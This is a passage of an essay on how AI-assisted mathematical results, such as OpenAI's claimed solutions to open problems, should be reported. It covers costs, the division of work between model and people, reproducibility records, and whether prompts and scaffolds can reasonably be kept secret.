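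Costs need careful wording too. Willison understood OpenAI to have spent less than $2,000 on each of its ten August results. But OpenAI's statement, which thezvi reproduces in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, gives roughly $2,000 as the cost of all the tokens needed to find the solutions, or about $200 each. That figure may cover only successful attempts, whereas a complete report would give the cost of everything the team tried.

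OpenAI's statement does describe the division of work clearly. The model found the arguments, people used the same model to prepare the manuscripts, and the model then formalised the results. In *Evaluating mathematical merit* (2026), Qi Guo, a mathematician at Renmin University of China, similarly recommends that researchers describe substantive AI use by function, such as literature search, counterexample search, proof repair or drafting. Guo would usually leave product names out of the main text, because they can act as advertising, and put exact system details in a separate reproducibility record when they are technically necessary. Guo would also count a clear account of failed approaches modestly in a paper's favour.

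Describing contributions by function helps assign credit, but it doesn't give enough detail to repeat a run. "AI assisted with proof repair" could describe one request to fix a sign or fifty expert objections. The separate record is therefore more important than Guo's wording suggests, at least when a paper makes a claim about what a model can do.

These are one mathematician's principles and don't bind anyone. Mathematicians have also begun to act collectively, issuing the Leiden Declaration in June 2026, which lists five risks according to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*. An independent advisory group at the Institute for Advanced Study has published recommendations that OpenAI says it drew on in October. OpenAI has promised better citations, exposition and presentation in future releases, which would help people read and check the papers but not repeat the runs.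 In *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, published later that month, OpenAI calls its manuscripts "a form of raw research data" and describes asking outside experts to organise groups to study them. Experimental scientists usually expect raw data to come with a description of how it was collected.

### Trade secrets and obsolete prompts

A company can object that its prompts and scaffolds are trade secrets. It would have less reason to build a system for coordinating agents if a rival could copy it. It can also argue that the prompts will soon be useless, since instructions that help one model may be unnecessary or harmful for the next.

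The two arguments conflict, because a prompt that will be worthless in six months is hardly worth keeping secret. The point about obsolescence is also only partly right. Readers want an old prompt mainly as evidence of how much the operator supplied, and it remains good evidence after the model has been retired. Some prompts can be reused, as when Ulyanov adapted OpenAI's cycle double cover prompt to prove a different conjecture.

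A company has a better case for keeping a commercial scaffold secret than for keeping a chat prompt secret, but it can still report the number of attempts, the total cost, the model version and what people contributed without publishing the scaffold. It could also let an independent group run the system on new problems. If it keeps all of this private, its theorems can still be checked in Lean, but outsiders have no good reason to believe its claims about how often the model succeeds.
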